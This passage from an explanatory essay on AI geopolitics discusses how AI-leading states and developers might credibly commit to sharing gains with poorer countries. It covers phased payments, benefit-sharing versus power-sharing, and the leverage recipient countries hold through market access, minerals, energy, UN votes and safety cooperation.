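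**Phased exchange** breaks one big promise into small ones. Instead of paying $20 billion at the end, the company could pay $2 billion a year for as long as recipient countries kept providing something it valued at more than that. Refusing to pay in any year would save only $2 billion and would end the arrangement. Justen also applies the idea to rivals. China might pause part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Phasing works badly if everyone knows which payment is the last, because the company would lose nothing it values by refusing to make it.

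All four remedies assume that the payer would rather not pay. Justen's main proposal, strategic benefit-sharing, covers cases in which the host state wants to share. That state might give allies supervised access to its best models if they stop weapons made with AI from spreading, or protect a country such as Taiwan that supplies parts it needs. Justen's precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which American money helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and also produced allies and customers. As a smaller example, Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites.

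Such sharing lasts only as long as it serves those who share. It also favours countries with something to trade, so Taiwan would do better than Ethiopia. Justen adds that countries might speed up their own AI programmes to be paid for slowing down, and that those left out might resent it.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Sharing benefits, such as money or supervised use of a model, leaves the relative strength of the two sides about the same. Sharing power changes it, for example by giving the recipient the trained weights of a frontier model, offensive weapons, or a veto over how a developer releases its systems. Justen admits that the line is blurry, because a very large payment that nobody can take back also makes the recipient stronger.

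A country that receives only benefits usually has no way to punish the giver for stopping, while a country with a veto or a copy of the model has some protection. Host states are most reluctant to share vetoes and model copies because these would make them keep their word. For most poorer countries, irrevocable shares may be the closest realistic substitute for that protection.

Justen's gravest warning is that a state far ahead in advanced AI might gain new weapons, enormous wealth and even protection from nuclear attack, and could then break almost any commitment with little penalty. In the opening example, the penalty for breaking the promise would fall while the gains rose. The belief that this will happen is enough for other states to refuse a deal that would have helped both sides, and a rival might even attack the leader's data centers first. Justen calls the examples speculative and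 offers no solution.

The warning applies less while the lead is small, as the short gap between open-weight and closed models suggests it is. It also applies less while two host states compete for other countries' support, because a poorer country cheated by one could turn to the other. Justen also notes that the gains may stay with companies, and a company can't ignore its own government's courts, however good its models are.

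### What countries without an AI industry could withhold

Access to their customers is probably these countries' best means of enforcing a promise, because its value to the developer grows with sales. Suppose a developer earns profits around the world in proportion to economic output. Africa would supply about 3% of them, India 4%, Southeast Asia 4% and Latin America 6%. No region alone could enforce a promise of 10% of the developer's profits, because even losing Latin America would cost the developer less than paying. Together the regions could enforce it, because they supply 17%. Africa alone could enforce a promise of 2%, so it may gain more from a modest promise than from a generous one it can't enforce.

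This estimate is an inference and is probably too favorable to the countries, which have fewer paying AI users than their output suggests. Shutting out a developer would also hurt users such as nurses, though less if their clinics can switch from its chatbot to an open-weight model. The host state might retaliate with tariffs.

Data gives countries less leverage, because they can withhold only what developers don't already have. Minerals don't give them much either. Congo mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in February 2025, the price more than doubled within a year. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and AI companies need little of it. Copper matters more for data centers, but many countries produce it, and an embargo would hurt every other buyer before it hurt AI companies.

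Energy could restore the old obsolescing bargain. Once a company had built a data center beside an Ethiopian dam, Ethiopia could tax it or cut its power. Companies know this, so they would ask for guarantees or build elsewhere. Ethiopia would also be selling electricity that many of its own people lack.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that host states may want diplomatic support and help enforcing export controls. African countries hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly and can withhold them the following year if a payment stops. Such votes therefore suit a phased exchange, but the US left the UN tax talks, which suggests that it does not value them highly.

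Cooperation on safety could become more valuable as AI becomes more dangerous. A country can inspect shipments for smuggled chips, shut down a group that misuses a model, or report an attack before it spreads. Host states cannot easily do these things in other countries. Asking for a share of the gains in return for the cost of this policing is an ordinary trade, but threatening to harbour dangerous developers would be a reckless way to bargain.

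Each of these levers works better when countries use it together, so the recipients face a commitment problem. A developer facing a boycott by fifty countries could offer ten of them free access if they left the boycott. Those ten would gain immediately, and the other forty might not matter enough to the developer for it to keep its promise to them.
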